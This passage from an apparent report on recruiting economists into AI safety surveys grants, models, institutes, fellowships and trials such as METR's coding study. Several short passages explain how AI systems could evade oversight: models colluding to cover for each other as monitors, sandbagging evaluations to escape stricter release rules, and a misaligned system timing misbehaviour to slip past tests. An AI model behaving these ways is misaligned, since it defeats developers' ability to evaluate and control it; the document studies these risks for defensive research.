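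Most of these results show that good behaviour is an equilibrium, but it may not be the only one. Two systems could instead settle on an equilibrium in which they cover for each other. Bergemann and colleagues leave this kind of collusion to future work, which is a serious gap for anyone who wants to use one model to monitor another.

### What a developer could use

Much of the paper is a contribution to economics. In 1987, Jean-Charles Rochet identified the condition that behaviour must meet for a designer to be able to bring it about with payments when people's preferences are private. Bergemann and colleagues extend this condition to agents that also differ in what they can do and learn something before they act. A computer can quickly check whether a particular policy meets the new condition, but finding the best policy is much harder. The check also requires numbers for how much each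 possible AI system values each action, which no developer has.

The rule about scores and freedom is easier to apply. Bergemann and colleagues quote the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, under which an AI system that reaches a dangerous level of capability faces stricter requirements before release. A strategic system could therefore gain freedom by scoring badly. The companies have a good reason for these policies that the paper's model leaves out. A more capable system can do more damage even if it is no more biased, for example in the hands of a criminal. The companies should keep the stricter requirements, but they could look for places in their policies where a low score brings more freedom, and base those decisions partly on facts that the system can't influence, such as how much computing power went into training it.

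Only academics have visibly taken up the work so far, which is unsurprising after three months. Tian has extended it, and Pinter cites it in a footnote. Koh has a position at Google DeepMind and could introduce the ideas there.

### Economists who needed no grant

Several economists wrote about AI risk without the Alignment Project, and their work gives some idea of what would have happened anyway.

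Gabor Pinter works at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks. In Pinter's model, firms hand computing capacity to AI agents. Each agent values both its firm's profit and a score that its owner doesn't care about, such as a test result, and it can divert capacity to raise that score. Pinter asks whether markets would discourage this diversion.

They do, through wages. When agents everywhere divert capacity, firms have less useful AI for people to work with, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes the remaining useful AI work more profitable, which gives each agent a reason to return to it. Suppose output is the square root of the product of labour and useful AI, and the number of workers is fixed. If agents divert half of the AI capacity, wages fall by 29% and an extra unit of useful AI work becomes 41% more profitable. If wages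 stayed the same, its profitability wouldn't change.

Shared risk works in the opposite direction. Pinter assumes that diversion makes a disaster more likely, and that the disaster destroys part of everyone's income but does not affect the agents' scores. This makes useful work less attractive to an agent. In the illustration, a 29% chance of losing all output would exactly cancel the 41% gain. An economy can therefore have two equilibria, one in which agents divert little and disaster is unlikely, and another in which they divert a lot because they expect disaster to wipe out the profits.

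Firms may also invest too much in AI because each ignores the risk it creates for the others, although Pinter constructs a two-industry case in which one industry invests too little. To see which equilibrium is realistic, Pinter asked AI models for plausible numbers. Their central answers implied a single equilibrium with fairly little diversion. This is weak evidence, and Pinter calls the exercise exploratory. The mechanism also works only on AI agents that already care about profit.

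Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn study developers instead. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, which UChicago Harris (2026) summarises, firms divide their resources between speed and safety. Being first is worth a great deal, and a catastrophe harms every firm no matter which firm causes it. As more firms enter, each puts a larger share into speed, and the race becomes more dangerous.

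Firms may keep racing even when they expect to lose by it. Suppose two firms compete for a prize of 60, each with an even chance of winning, and a catastrophe would cost each of them 200. The chance of catastrophe is 30% if both race and 25% if only one does. When both race, each expects 30 − 60 = −30. A firm that dropped out while its rival continued would expect −50, so it stays in. If neither raced, both would get zero, but each would then have a reason to start, because a firm racing alone expects 60 − 50 = 10. This invented example shows why the head of an AI company might sincerely ask for regulation while building as fast as possible.

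Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that restricting computing power can backfire when there are only a few firms, because firms with more resources may spend some of them on safety. A government project that puts safety first could slow the others down.

Pinter mentions two more theories by economists. Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes (2025) treat AI as software that spreads itself and evolves by natural selection, and Sylvain Chassang (2026) asks whether agents that care about human welfare survive among agents that may not care about it.

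| Work | When it appeared | Did an Alignment Project grant pay for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ely and Szentes | 2025 | No, too early |
| Fudenberg and Liang | September 2025 | No, too early |
| Dworczak and Smolin's *Robust Trust* | Submitted to EC by 9 February 2026 | No, though its authors won one soon after |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | By June 2026 | Unlikely, four months after the awards |
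| Chassang | 2026 | Unclear |
| Bergemann and colleagues | September 2026 | Yes |
| Pinter | October 2026 | No sign of it in the acknowledgements |

Economists were taking up the subject anyway. Five months before the Institute announced any awards, Fudenberg and Liang had written about handing decisions to an AI system of unknown alignment, the situation that Bergemann and colleagues study. Koh had already written with Gillian Hadfield about AI agents. It is very unlikely that all three authors would have ignored AI without the grant.

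The grant more plausibly changed what Bergemann and colleagues wrote about. Most of the unfunded papers are about markets, races or evolution, which economists can study without learning how developers test models. Bergemann and colleagues deal with sandbagging and with weak systems that oversee strong ones, and they cite dozens of papers by AI safety researchers. They thank Jacob Pfau, who worked on the Institute's alignment team. In February the Institute described their project as a framework for balancing capability and safety, with work on how an AI system adapts to its user over time and what designers should let it remember. Neither adaptation nor memory is central to the September paper, so they seem to have moved closer to the Institute's concerns after winning the grant.

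If that reading is right, the funding redirected, and perhaps sped up, the work of people who would have written about AI anyway. That may be good value, because Bergemann and Morris have more influence over what other theorists consider interesting than almost anyone the Institute could have hired for the same sum. Dworczak and Smolin are a weaker case, because they had a paper on trust in a possibly misaligned adviser before they received the award. But the call for proposals opened six months before the EC deadline, so it might have prompted that paper too.

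### The round that was due in the summer

When the British government announced the awards in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, it promised a second round that summer. The UK AI Security Institute repeated the promise on its *Our priority research areas* page, but later replaced it with a notice that a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely, and told researchers to look out for other academic grants. It directs them to a page that describes the Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025 with grants of up to £200,000, and a programme on wider social risks that has closed.

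This hurts recruitment in particular. A professor who heard about the first round in September 2025 had already missed it. If she then spent the spring reading about alignment and finding a machine-learning colleague, in time for a summer deadline that never came, she will be harder to persuade next time.

The Institute also lost people who had run the fund. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving for family reasons to start a nonprofit in California but would keep advising the Institute. He founded the nonprofit, Resolution, with Pfau, another member of the alignment team and researchers from Timaeus, which studies how neural networks learn. The departures may explain why the second round didn't happen. They could also affect the first round, because the Institute had offered grantees its alignment team's help throughout their projects.

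*Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that Resolution, whose founders left the Alignment Project, received a grant more than four times the size of that fund from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). The grant includes $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power Resolution needs. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation, while the Alignment Project took almost seven months from opening its call to announcing its awards.

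Resolution lists mechanism design and games between programs that read each other's code among its interests, so an economic theorist could work there. But most of its $160 million is for its own staff and computing, with only a small budget for grants to outsiders. A theorist who wants some of that money will usually have to work at Resolution, whereas Bergemann and Morris could accept the Institute's grant and stay at Yale and MIT.

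## Founding economics institutes and hiring economists

Bergemann and Morris could take a grant because Yale and MIT already paid their salaries. Other funders have tried to give economists a lasting place to work on AI by founding an institute, running a research programme or hiring them at organisations that test AI systems.

### Seven years at Oxford

The Global Priorities Institute opened at the University of Oxford in 2018 to study how people who want to do the most good should use their money and time. It combined philosophy with economics because many of its questions involve both. For example, how much a government should spend to make human extinction less likely depends on how much future people count morally and on what safety costs. The institute studied AI among many other topics, including population growth and animal welfare.

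Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of £2,410,953 over five years. According to Longterm Wiki's *Global Priorities Institute*, the money was for three early-career research fellows in philosophy or economics, two operations staff, a larger office and visitors.

The institute did well with junior economists. Its predoctoral fellows worked on their own projects while assisting economists at Oxford. It lists 14 placements for them, including two at Chicago, two at the London School of Economics and one at Stanford. Such fellowships are a common route to a good doctorate, so some fellows would probably have reached similar universities anyway.

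The Global Priorities Institute's offer to senior economists was weaker. Its *Current job openings* page describes contracts of two or four years. A leading journal can take two years to accept one paper, so an economist with a tenure-track offer had good reason to turn Oxford down. Even the director, Vivalt, was on leave from the University of Toronto and would still go back in the autumn to teach, as she explained in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*. She came to see the economics team as a small base for a wider network, because each university wants a spread of specialists and few professors can move to the same place.

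The institute lists about 43 economics papers by its staff, affiliates and outside contributors to its working papers. It files five of them under AI, and only one, *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (2024), is directly about misaligned systems. The institute's philosophers and their co-authors wrote more on AI risk, with 13 items that include several by Elliott Thornley on how to build agents that let people shut them down. One of Thornley's solutions relies on incomplete preferences, which economic theorists have studied for decades.

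*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, by Eric Chen, Alexis Ghersengorin and Sami Petersen, is about using the gaps in an AI system's memory to screen for misalignment, as Hadfield and Koh summarise it. An invented example shows how this could work. A developer gives a system nine tests and then one real task. The system can't tell the ten apart and remembers nothing from one to the next. A misaligned system wants to misbehave on the real task, but the developer scraps it if it misbehaves in a test. If it misbehaves with probability p each time, it gets what it wants with probability

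p(1 − p)⁹.

A system without a memory does best by misbehaving one time in ten, which succeeds only 3.9% of the time. The nine tests catch it 61% of the time, and if it reaches the real task, it still behaves well nine times in ten. A system with a memory would count the tests, behave well during all nine, and always misbehave afterwards.

The protection disappears when real tasks greatly outnumber tests. A system that misbehaved once in 100,000 tasks would almost certainly pass nine tests and almost certainly misbehave at least once in a million real tasks. The method also depends on tests that look real, like the simulated markets that Conitzer and Oesterheld proposed.

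Another paper on the institute's list, *Existential Risk and Growth*, by Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues that faster technological progress can lower the total risk of catastrophe. Suppose humanity must pass through a dangerous stage with a 1% chance of extinction each year. If the stage lasts 50 years, the total risk is about 40%, and if faster progress shortens it to 25 years, the risk drops to 22%. But if moving faster also doubles the yearly risk to 2%, the total risk is again about 40%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that richer societies will give up more consumption for safety. The argument is useful for deciding whether to slow AI down, but economists can't use growth theory to work out how much more dangerous a faster race would be.

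The institute closed at the end of July 2025, nine months after it published a new *GPI Economics Research Agenda* (2024). It has given no public reason. Vivalt had already resigned for personal reasons. She had acknowledged that tighter funding called for some different decisions, though she said money was not why a doctoral fellowship would run less often. The institute's place in Oxford's philosophy faculty may also have made hiring harder. The Future of Humanity Institute, which was attached to the same faculty and closed in 2024, had found it nearly impossible to arrange senior posts for people from other faculties. A funder who wants economists should probably put an institute in an economics department, or at least get that department to agree to joint appointments before the institute opens.

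Some of the people involved stayed active in the field after the institute closed. Basil Halperin, then an economics student at MIT, was a Global Priorities Fellow in 2022, on a programme that the Forethought Foundation ran with the institute's help. He and Trammell later helped with the white paper that began the best-known research programme on the economics of transformative AI. Halperin also reviewed a trial of AI coding tools by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Both men were already interested in long-run growth, so the fellowship and the institute may have done more to introduce them to colleagues than to change what they studied.

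### Sixteen chapters on transformative AI

That programme belongs to the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a network of mostly American economists who keep their university jobs. The programme offers them a conference, a critique of their paper and a chapter in a book rather than a salary. A workshop at Asilomar in California in March 2024 contributed to the *ETAI White Paper* (2024) that November, and then to the agenda of nine grand challenges by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. The Stanford conference followed in September 2025, with funding from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Microsoft.

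In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek report that, as organisers, they asked all the authors to "suspend disbelief" and start from a world with millions of AI systems, each as good as the best human experts and far faster. The request addressed an obstacle, because economists like to work from data and there were no data on such a world.

The book has sixteen chapters. The table sorts them by main subject.

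| Main subject | Chapters |
|---|---|
| Innovation, science and economic measurement | 4 |
| Markets, firms and AI agents | 4 |
| Jobs, wages and wellbeing | 4 |
| Information and central planning | 2 |
| Taxation | 1 |
| Catastrophic risk | 1 |

One chapter in sixteen is about catastrophe. On a generous count, Hadfield and Koh's chapter on AI agents also qualifies, because it discusses alignment and collusion. This share is roughly in line with the agenda, where safety is one challenge in nine, and with the wider literature. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?* says that much of the economics of AI treats the subject as labour economics.

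In the chapter on catastrophe, Charles Jones, who had earlier weighed economic growth against the risk of extinction, asks how much a society should spend on reducing the risk from AI. Economists often answer such questions by looking at what people pay to avoid small risks of death. American agencies value preventing one expected death at roughly $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than the country produces per person in a year. On that reasoning, even a selfish generation should spend a great deal. But if the spending lowered the risk by only a hundredth of a percentage point, it would be worth $1,000 per person. The right amount therefore depends on how much safety spending reduces the risk, and economists would have to get that estimate from AI researchers.

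Some of the other chapters bear on safety indirectly. Ben Jones writes about bottlenecks, the parts of research that AI can't speed up. Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, 80 of thinking and 20 of experiments. An AI system that did all the thinking instantly would finish it in 20 weeks, five times as fast. A weaker system that worked only ten times as fast as people but could do 95 weeks' worth of the work would finish in 14.5 weeks, almost seven times as fast. Agrawal and colleagues summarize Jones as concluding that covering many tasks matters more than extreme ability at a few. The same arithmetic applies to AI research, where bottlenecks affect how suddenly AI systems could start to improve each other, and so how much warning governments would get.

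The programme has also introduced prominent economists to alignment. Hadfield and Koh thank Daron Acemoglu, Jean Tirole, Drew Fudenberg and Stephen Morris for comments on their chapter, which explains the alignment problem to economists as a problem of incomplete contracts. Fudenberg and Morris were already working on such questions, so the chapter did not recruit them. It may have more influence on readers who come to the book for its chapters on wages. A funder who wants proposals for AI policy will need another outlet, because the NBER doesn't allow its authors to recommend policies.

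### A randomised trial of coding tools

Economists can also contribute a method, the randomised trial. Development economists have used it since the 1990s to test whether schemes such as deworming pills or small loans help people. METR used it to measure how much AI tools speed up programmers, partly because much of AI research is programming, and AI that speeds up AI research could leave less time to make AI safe. Joel Becker, who led the study with Nate Rush, had worked as a research assistant in economics before he joined METR.

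Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their large software projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned to allow or prohibit AI. The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

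The coin flip matters because developers normally choose when to use AI. If they use it mostly on easy tasks, those tasks will finish sooner even if AI is no help. Defining the tasks in advance also matters, because other studies count lines of code or finished changes, and AI can increase both without saving anyone time. In this trial, developers wrote 47% more lines per hour of expected work when they could use AI, so counting lines would have shown a large gain.

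The table shows the results for a task that takes an hour without AI.

| | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 37 |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 37 |
| Developers' forecast before the work | 46 |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 48 |
| Measured | 71 |

AI made the developers 19% slower, but they still believed it had made them 20% faster. In the raw averages, the tasks with AI took 34% longer, but random assignment had put slightly harder tasks in that group. Becker and colleagues corrected for this using the developers' forecasts of how long each task would take.

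The result is narrow. The developers knew their projects extremely well, which left less for AI to add, and they accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Becker and colleagues warned that other programmers, or later tools, might do much better. The estimate was also uncertain, with a range from 2% to 39% slower. The finding about developers' beliefs is more useful for AI safety. They were wrong about their own speed after weeks of practice, so a company's survey of its staff is poor evidence of how much AI is speeding up its research.

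The study cost little compared with the grants in earlier sections. The developers worked for roughly 490 hours at $150 an hour, for a total of about $74,000 before METR's own salaries.

### When people refuse the control group

METR began a second study in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. By then the tools had improved, and many developers did not want to work without them. METR (2026) reports that 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks because they might have had to do them without AI. Other developers declined to take part, and METR had made this worse by cutting pay to $50 an hour.

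Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks. AI cuts three of them to six minutes each and doesn't speed up the other seven, so it saves her 27% of her time overall. If she submits only those seven to the trial, the results will show no time savings from AI.

The original developers now appeared to be 18% faster with AI and the new ones 4% faster, but both estimates were too uncertain to rule out a slowdown. METR thinks the true gains were probably larger but calls its data very weak evidence of how much larger. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the figures and found a 6% speed-up overall, and 12% on tasks where the developers had expected a big gain. This fits METR's explanation, since developers held back tasks with large expected gains.

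Economists call this problem "selection", and James Heckman shared a Nobel prize for his work on it. METR has considered several remedies, such as running short, well-paid experiments, or assigning each developer to use AI for every task or for none. The second option would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join. Applied economists routinely choose between designs like these, and that skill may be a better reason for a safety organisation to hire one than expertise in contract theory.

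### A market staffed by AI

At Microsoft, economists and algorithmic game theorists helped build a test of AI agents that trade with each other. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which AI assistants ordered meals for customers from AI agents that represented restaurants. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 restaurants. Each assistant had to search, ask questions, compare offers and pay.

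The measure of success comes from economics. It is the customer's gain, which is the value of the meal to her minus the price. A meal has a fixed value if it meets all her requirements and no value otherwise. Suppose she wants a dish that usually costs $11, at a restaurant with live music. In the experiment, such a meal is worth twice the usual price, or $22. She gains $10 if she pays $12 at a restaurant with live music, but loses $9 if she pays $9 at one without it.

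Bansal and colleagues compared the assistants with simple rules that each lacked some information, such as buying the cheapest matching dish without checking for live music, which let them separate failures of search from failures of judgement. The strongest models came close to the best possible result when given the three best matches, but the assistants did worse when they had to search for themselves. Increasing the number of search results from three to a hundred reduced customers' total gains by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

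One reason was that the assistants tended to accept the first offer they received. Answering first gave a restaurant a 10- to 30-fold advantage over offering a better deal. If two restaurants are equally good, a tenfold advantage means the faster one gets about 91% of the orders. A restaurant owner in that market should therefore spend money on speed before food or lower prices.

This can happen without any one assistant being misaligned, because each tries to serve its customer but together they reward the wrong sellers. Newer models have replaced all of those tested and may compare offers more carefully. Microsoft released the software, so other researchers can test whether they do. The Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners later asked for test environments of this kind in their $10 million call. An economic theorist could join such a project by designing the market's rules, such as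 one that holds back all offers for a minute and then shows them together.

### What the employers want

AI companies mostly hire economists to measure or forecast AI's effects on the economy. Ronnie Chatterji became OpenAI's first chief economist in 2024, and his chapter in the NBER volume is about how firms will reorganise when expertise is cheap. Anthropic's economists publish an index of the work people do with Claude. These economists could give governments early warning of job losses, but they don't work on making models safer. Koh, who has a post at Google DeepMind and researches how to control AI systems, is closer to a safety economist.

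Becker works at METR with Tom Cunningham, an economist who previously did economic research at OpenAI. The economists most visibly connected with the UK AI Security Institute are its grantees, who have stayed at their universities.

A planner who counts economists at AI organisations should therefore ask what each one does. The count also changes quickly. In *Economists, mobilize*, Joel Becker names Cunningham, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Tamay Besiroglu as influential people who left academic economics or might otherwise have gone into it. Aschenbrenner worked on alignment at OpenAI and then started an investment fund. Besiroglu helped found Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, and later a company that aims to automate jobs. All three stayed in AI, but only Cunningham later moved to a safety organisation.

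### Should economists mobilise?

Becker wants many more economists to follow. He borrows an argument from Cunningham, who thinks there is more than a 10% chance that AI will outperform people at virtually all non-physical tasks within ten years, and that economists should treat this as urgently as the Second World War or Covid. Becker argues that so few people work in the field that a capable economist could make an important contribution quickly. He wants economists to concentrate on when AI will sharply speed up AI research, how soon superhuman systems would follow, and what governments should do about it. He gives low priority to most studies of how existing tools affect ordinary jobs.

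In a short forum post, Chris Leong called the economics of transformative AI overrated as a field. He thinks economics has some useful ideas but a poor record on advanced AI, and that it tends to make people expect too ordinary a future. He would have supported building the field five years earlier, but because new fields take years to mature, he now prefers practical projects in which economists are one group among several.

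METR's trial gives both of them some support. Becker is right that a few people with training in economics can do important work quickly, because the trial tested tools from February to June 2025 and the paper was out in July. But the economists who forecast the result were as wrong as the machine-learning experts. They overestimated what AI could do, whereas Leong would expect them to underestimate it. The trial therefore shows the value of economists' methods but not of their judgement. Predicting how much a coding tool helps is also a much smaller question than predicting transformative AI. For the larger question, the NBER's organisers had to ask economists to suspend disbelief, and most of the chapters were still about markets, work and growth.

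Leong's point about time is a strong argument against institutes. The Global Priorities Institute's economics list gained one paper directly about misaligned AI in seven years. The argument is weaker against the NBER, which went from a first workshop to a full conference in 18 months, and weaker still against hiring. His preference for mixed teams is also consistent with this evidence. METR and Microsoft both put economists alongside people who build or test AI systems, and philosophers did most of the alignment work at Oxford.

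Becker's advice fits poorly with his best-known study, which measured tools that were out of date within months. He could reply that the method is still useful after the tools have changed, and he does call for more trials of AI on technical work. But METR's second study shows that the method gets harder to use as the tools improve, which is a reason to run such trials early and to employ someone who understands selection effects. Becker says that much of METR's work falls embarrassingly short of what the subject needs. If so, one or two more economists there would probably do more for AI safety than the same number at a new institute, which would first need premises, a director and a research question.

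## Recruiting established researchers or training new specialists

A funder who wants more economists in AI safety, at METR for example, can recruit a senior economist, retrain an early-career researcher from another field, train a newcomer in an AI safety programme, or pay for a safety-minded student to learn from an established game theorist.

### What each route offers

A senior economist brings students and influence as well as her own time. She may also ease a shortage in AI safety, which has many people early in their careers and few experienced managers, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding* by the careers charity 80,000 Hours. The charity cites an estimate that programmes will train about 2,000 research fellows in 2026. Only a little over a thousand people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2025, so experienced supervisors are scarce.

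A postdoc in economics already knows how to do research but has not yet built a reputation on another subject, so she gives up less by moving to AI safety than an established economist would. If a single summer is enough for her to make the switch, recruiting her takes less time than training a new specialist.

New specialists usually have less to offer at first than established researchers. But they can work on safety full time, and they won't be judged by economics departments on whether they publish in the field's top five journals.

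A student who already cares about AI safety needs technical training more than persuasion. A game theorist can provide that training over a five- or six-year doctorate, leaving the student fluent in both subjects.

### Converting researchers from other fields

PIBBSS, short for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems, has run a fellowship since 2022 that pairs researchers from other disciplines with mentors in AI alignment. The 2022 fellowship had 20 fellows, about two of them from economics, and paid them $3,000 a month for three months. The organisers judged that it had made a significant difference to 12 of the 20, many of whom had known little or nothing about AI risk, but acknowledged that it was largely too early to tell who would stay.

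The fellowship easily attracted philosophers, physicists and brain scientists, but it had trouble attracting theoretical social scientists, including institutional economists. Academic incentives also tended to make fellows aim for papers rather than forum posts, so other researchers had less to read and criticise by the end of the summer. The organisers decided to be more careful about accepting people with conflicting incentives. A programme for economists can't easily do the same, because nearly everyone it would recruit works in a department that judges them by their publications.

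The 18 fellows of 2023 had about three more years of research experience on average, according to PIBBSS's *Retrospective* (2024). Most of them studied natural systems rather than social ones. The clearest example of a researcher moving into AI safety was Gabriel Weil, an assistant professor of law, who wrote about using strict liability and punitive damages to make AI developers bear the risks they create. A developer that would go bankrupt in a disaster has too little reason to prevent one, a problem economists would recognise. Another fellow, Cecilia Wood, studied agents that can rewrite their own goals, which the standard economic theory of rational choice doesn't allow for.

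None of the twelve projects from 2024 is clearly in economics. The closest is Aron Vallinder's study of how cooperation evolves among language models, which the Cooperative AI Foundation supported. The most senior fellow to move into AI safety that year was Yevgeny Liokumovich, an assistant professor at Toronto who worked on the mathematics of how neural networks learn. PIBBSS reports that he may supervise doctoral students in AI safety after his summer fellowship.

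The organisation, now called Principles of Intelligence, lists economics among the fields it wants and has raised the stipend to $4,000 a month plus help with housing. It plans another group of about 20, based in Cape Town from November 2026 (PIBBSS, 2026). The fellowship has shown that researchers from other fields can move into AI safety, but economists have so far been too small a share of its fellows to show whether this works for them.

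A useful comparison is the fellowship that the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, ran only for philosophers. Open Philanthropy recommended $1,433,000 for the fellowship, a workshop and some competition prizes. According to the center's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023*, the fellows produced eighteen papers. That is roughly $80,000 a paper if all the money is counted.

The fellowship also led to a special issue of *Philosophical Studies* on AI safety. A programme for economists could copy this, since a special issue gives researchers new to AI safety a place to publish that their departments respect. But philosophers probably move into AI safety more easily than economists, because conceptual questions about AI are already normal work in their field. One of the fellows was Elliott Thornley, whose research on shutting down AI systems is also part of the Global Priorities Institute's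 output, so adding the two programmes' successes together could count him twice.

### Training newcomers

MATS is the largest of the training programmes. In each round, it places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors for ten to twelve weeks, and it now runs three rounds a year. According to MATS, 80% of the alumni who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security.

The surveys behind such figures are less reliable. In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 of them (46%) responded. Of these, 49% had jobs or internships in alignment and 29% did alignment research independently, 78% in total. If no non-respondents worked on alignment, the share among all alumni would be 36%. The true share is probably much closer to 78%, but "independently" covers both researchers who are doing well and people who can't find a job.

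A later survey, from the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents. MATS (2026) warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer, and treats the results as an upper bound. Its figures on employers are hard to use. The breakdown by cohort, which covers 106 people, implies that 101 work at AI safety organisations and 86 at leading AI companies, but the accompanying text gives 50% to 80% or more for AI safety organisations. About 64% of the 106 had published something since the programme, and a third had a paper at a top conference.

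Respondents said MATS had helped them mainly by improving their skills (32 mentions), strengthening their résumés (30), and providing professional connections (24) and references (21). Skills make a researcher more productive. A better résumé may only decide which of two good candidates gets a job, so that AI safety gains only the difference between what the two would contribute. 80,000 Hours thinks this difference is often large, because few applicants have what employers want.

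An economist who applied to the experimental track at MATS would be at a disadvantage. Research skill makes up half of the score, but MATS multiplies that part by 0.6 if the applicant's experience is far from the research on offer. An economist with perfect marks for research skill would therefore get 30 points out of 100 for it rather than 50. She could apply to the theory track instead.

According to MATS (2026), scores on a standard coding test in three admissions rounds predicted who got in but not how well mentors rated them afterwards. A programme that wants economists could drop such a test and lose very little.

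Some newcomers bring economic methods to AI safety long before they are established researchers. On the funding site Manifund, a first-year Oxford student of philosophy, politics and economics asked for a grant to recheck published safety evaluations. Researchers who treat closely related test questions as independent get confidence intervals that are too narrow, which can make a borderline dangerous model look safe. Econometricians learn to spot that mistake early.

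### Students with game theorists as teachers

The Cooperative AI Foundation comes closest to offering the mixed route. Its 2025 summer school in England brought together over 65 students and early-career professionals, and the teachers included Vincent Conitzer, Ariel Procaccia and Michael Wellman (Cooperative AI Foundation, *Cooperative AI Summer School 2025*, 2025). Conitzer and Wellman had received AI safety grants in 2015, and their teaching of newcomers ten years later is a benefit that a list of their papers would not show.

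The Cooperative AI Foundation also awards doctoral fellowships. It described the first group of fellows in *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2025) and the second in *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026). The counts in the last three rows of the table are based on the fellows' own profiles.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 177 | 240 |
| Fellows | 16 | 14 |
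| Fellows taking a doctorate in economics | 0 | 0 |
| Fellows with a background partly in economics | 1 | 1 |
| Fellows with an algorithmic game theorist as supervisor | 3 | 2 |

(The Foundation's impact report gives 150 applications for 2025, but the 35% rise that the Foundation announced for 2026 fits 177.)

Only five of the 30 fellows are students learning from an established game theorist. Most of the others study machine learning or related parts of computer science. The fellowships are popular, but they have not brought in anyone from an economics PhD program. A student of Drew Fudenberg or Stephen Morris would be an obvious candidate.

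Many of the fellows were already in the field. The 2025 group includes two members of Conitzer's lab, a research engineer at the Foundation, and Rachel Freedman, who had worked with Conitzer on kidney exchange years before. The fellowship may help them do better work, but it did not bring them into the field. Conitzer's lab has too few graduates to show whether recruiting or training works better, since most of its students have yet to finish.

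### Why placement rates mislead

Suppose 80% of a programme's alumni work in AI safety. The programme's effect could be anything from zero to 80 percentage points, depending on how many would work in the field without it. 80,000 Hours gives the example of BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses. Nearly 1,000 of its students now have full-time jobs in AI safety. If the courses made each of them about 10% more likely to enter the field, BlueDot deserves credit for nearly 100 careers. The 10% is a guess, and the number of careers credited to BlueDot is proportional to it.

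Selective programmes pick people who are likely to enter the field. About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, and about 120 received offers. References from AI safety organisations predicted selection better than any other type of reference, and applicants who have one already know people in the field. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, a study of more than 600 LinkedIn profiles, found that 15% of MATS alumni had already done another fellowship. Across nine programmes, about a fifth of alumni had done more than one, so adding up the programmes' successes counts some people twice. The study relied on quick, subjective judgements and missed alumni who don't mention a fellowship online.

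Placement rates can also understate a programme's effect. A count of job changes misses a professor who stays in her economics department but spends a quarter of her time on AI safety, even though she may have persuaded three doctoral students to write about sandbagging.

Tracking applicants who narrowly missed out would help separate a programme's effect from the effect of selecting stronger applicants. MATS put about 63 applicants on a waiting list for summer 2026. It found that applications explain at most about a quarter of the variation in mentors' ratings, so people just above and just below the cutoff are probably similar. Suppose that in two years 80% of the 120 fellows and 60% of the 63 people on the waiting list work in AI safety. The programme's effect would then be about 20 percentage points.

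Even that estimate would have a margin of error of about 14 points either way. For a fellowship with 20 people in each group, the margin would be about 28 points, which is larger than the effect. PIBBSS would have to combine several years of applicants to learn much. Some people on a waiting list also later get a place or join another programme, which makes the effect look smaller than it is. None of these programmes appears to have published a comparison of this kind.

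### A cost model from 2023

In 2023, the Center for AI Safety tried to compare programmes for students and professionals. It measured them in years of work by an average research scientist on a topic as relevant to safety as making models resist deliberately misleading inputs. Its staff and outside practitioners supplied most of the numbers. They valued a professor's time at ten times a scientist's, and an engineer's or doctoral student's at a tenth of a scientist's.

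| Programme | Cost | Estimated research years | Years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Safety competition | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Workshop at NeurIPS | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Funding one excellent scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
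| Funding one excellent doctoral student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

On these figures, a party was worth almost twice as much as a year of an excellent scientist's work and cost about 1% as much. The Center for AI Safety explained that the party cost about $15 per guest, many of the guests were professors, and the model assumed that attending would shift each guest's research very slightly for years afterwards. These small shifts added up to a large total across many professors and long careers, but nobody had measured them.

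The comparison between students and professionals depends heavily on how the value of research changes over time. The model discounted research by 20% for each year of delay, on the grounds that early researchers have more influence on a growing field. A year of research eight years from now, when an undergraduate might finish a doctorate, is then worth 0.8⁸, or 17%, of a year today. Someone who thinks research becomes 20% more valuable each year, because researchers will have better AI models to study, would value it at 1.2⁸, or 430%. This 25-fold difference can reverse the ranking of students and professionals.

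The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* describes its model's assumptions as "first-pass guesses", and the model covers machine-learning researchers rather than economists. The model still shows which inputs a planner has to estimate.

### What an added year of research costs

A simpler calculation needs only five inputs:

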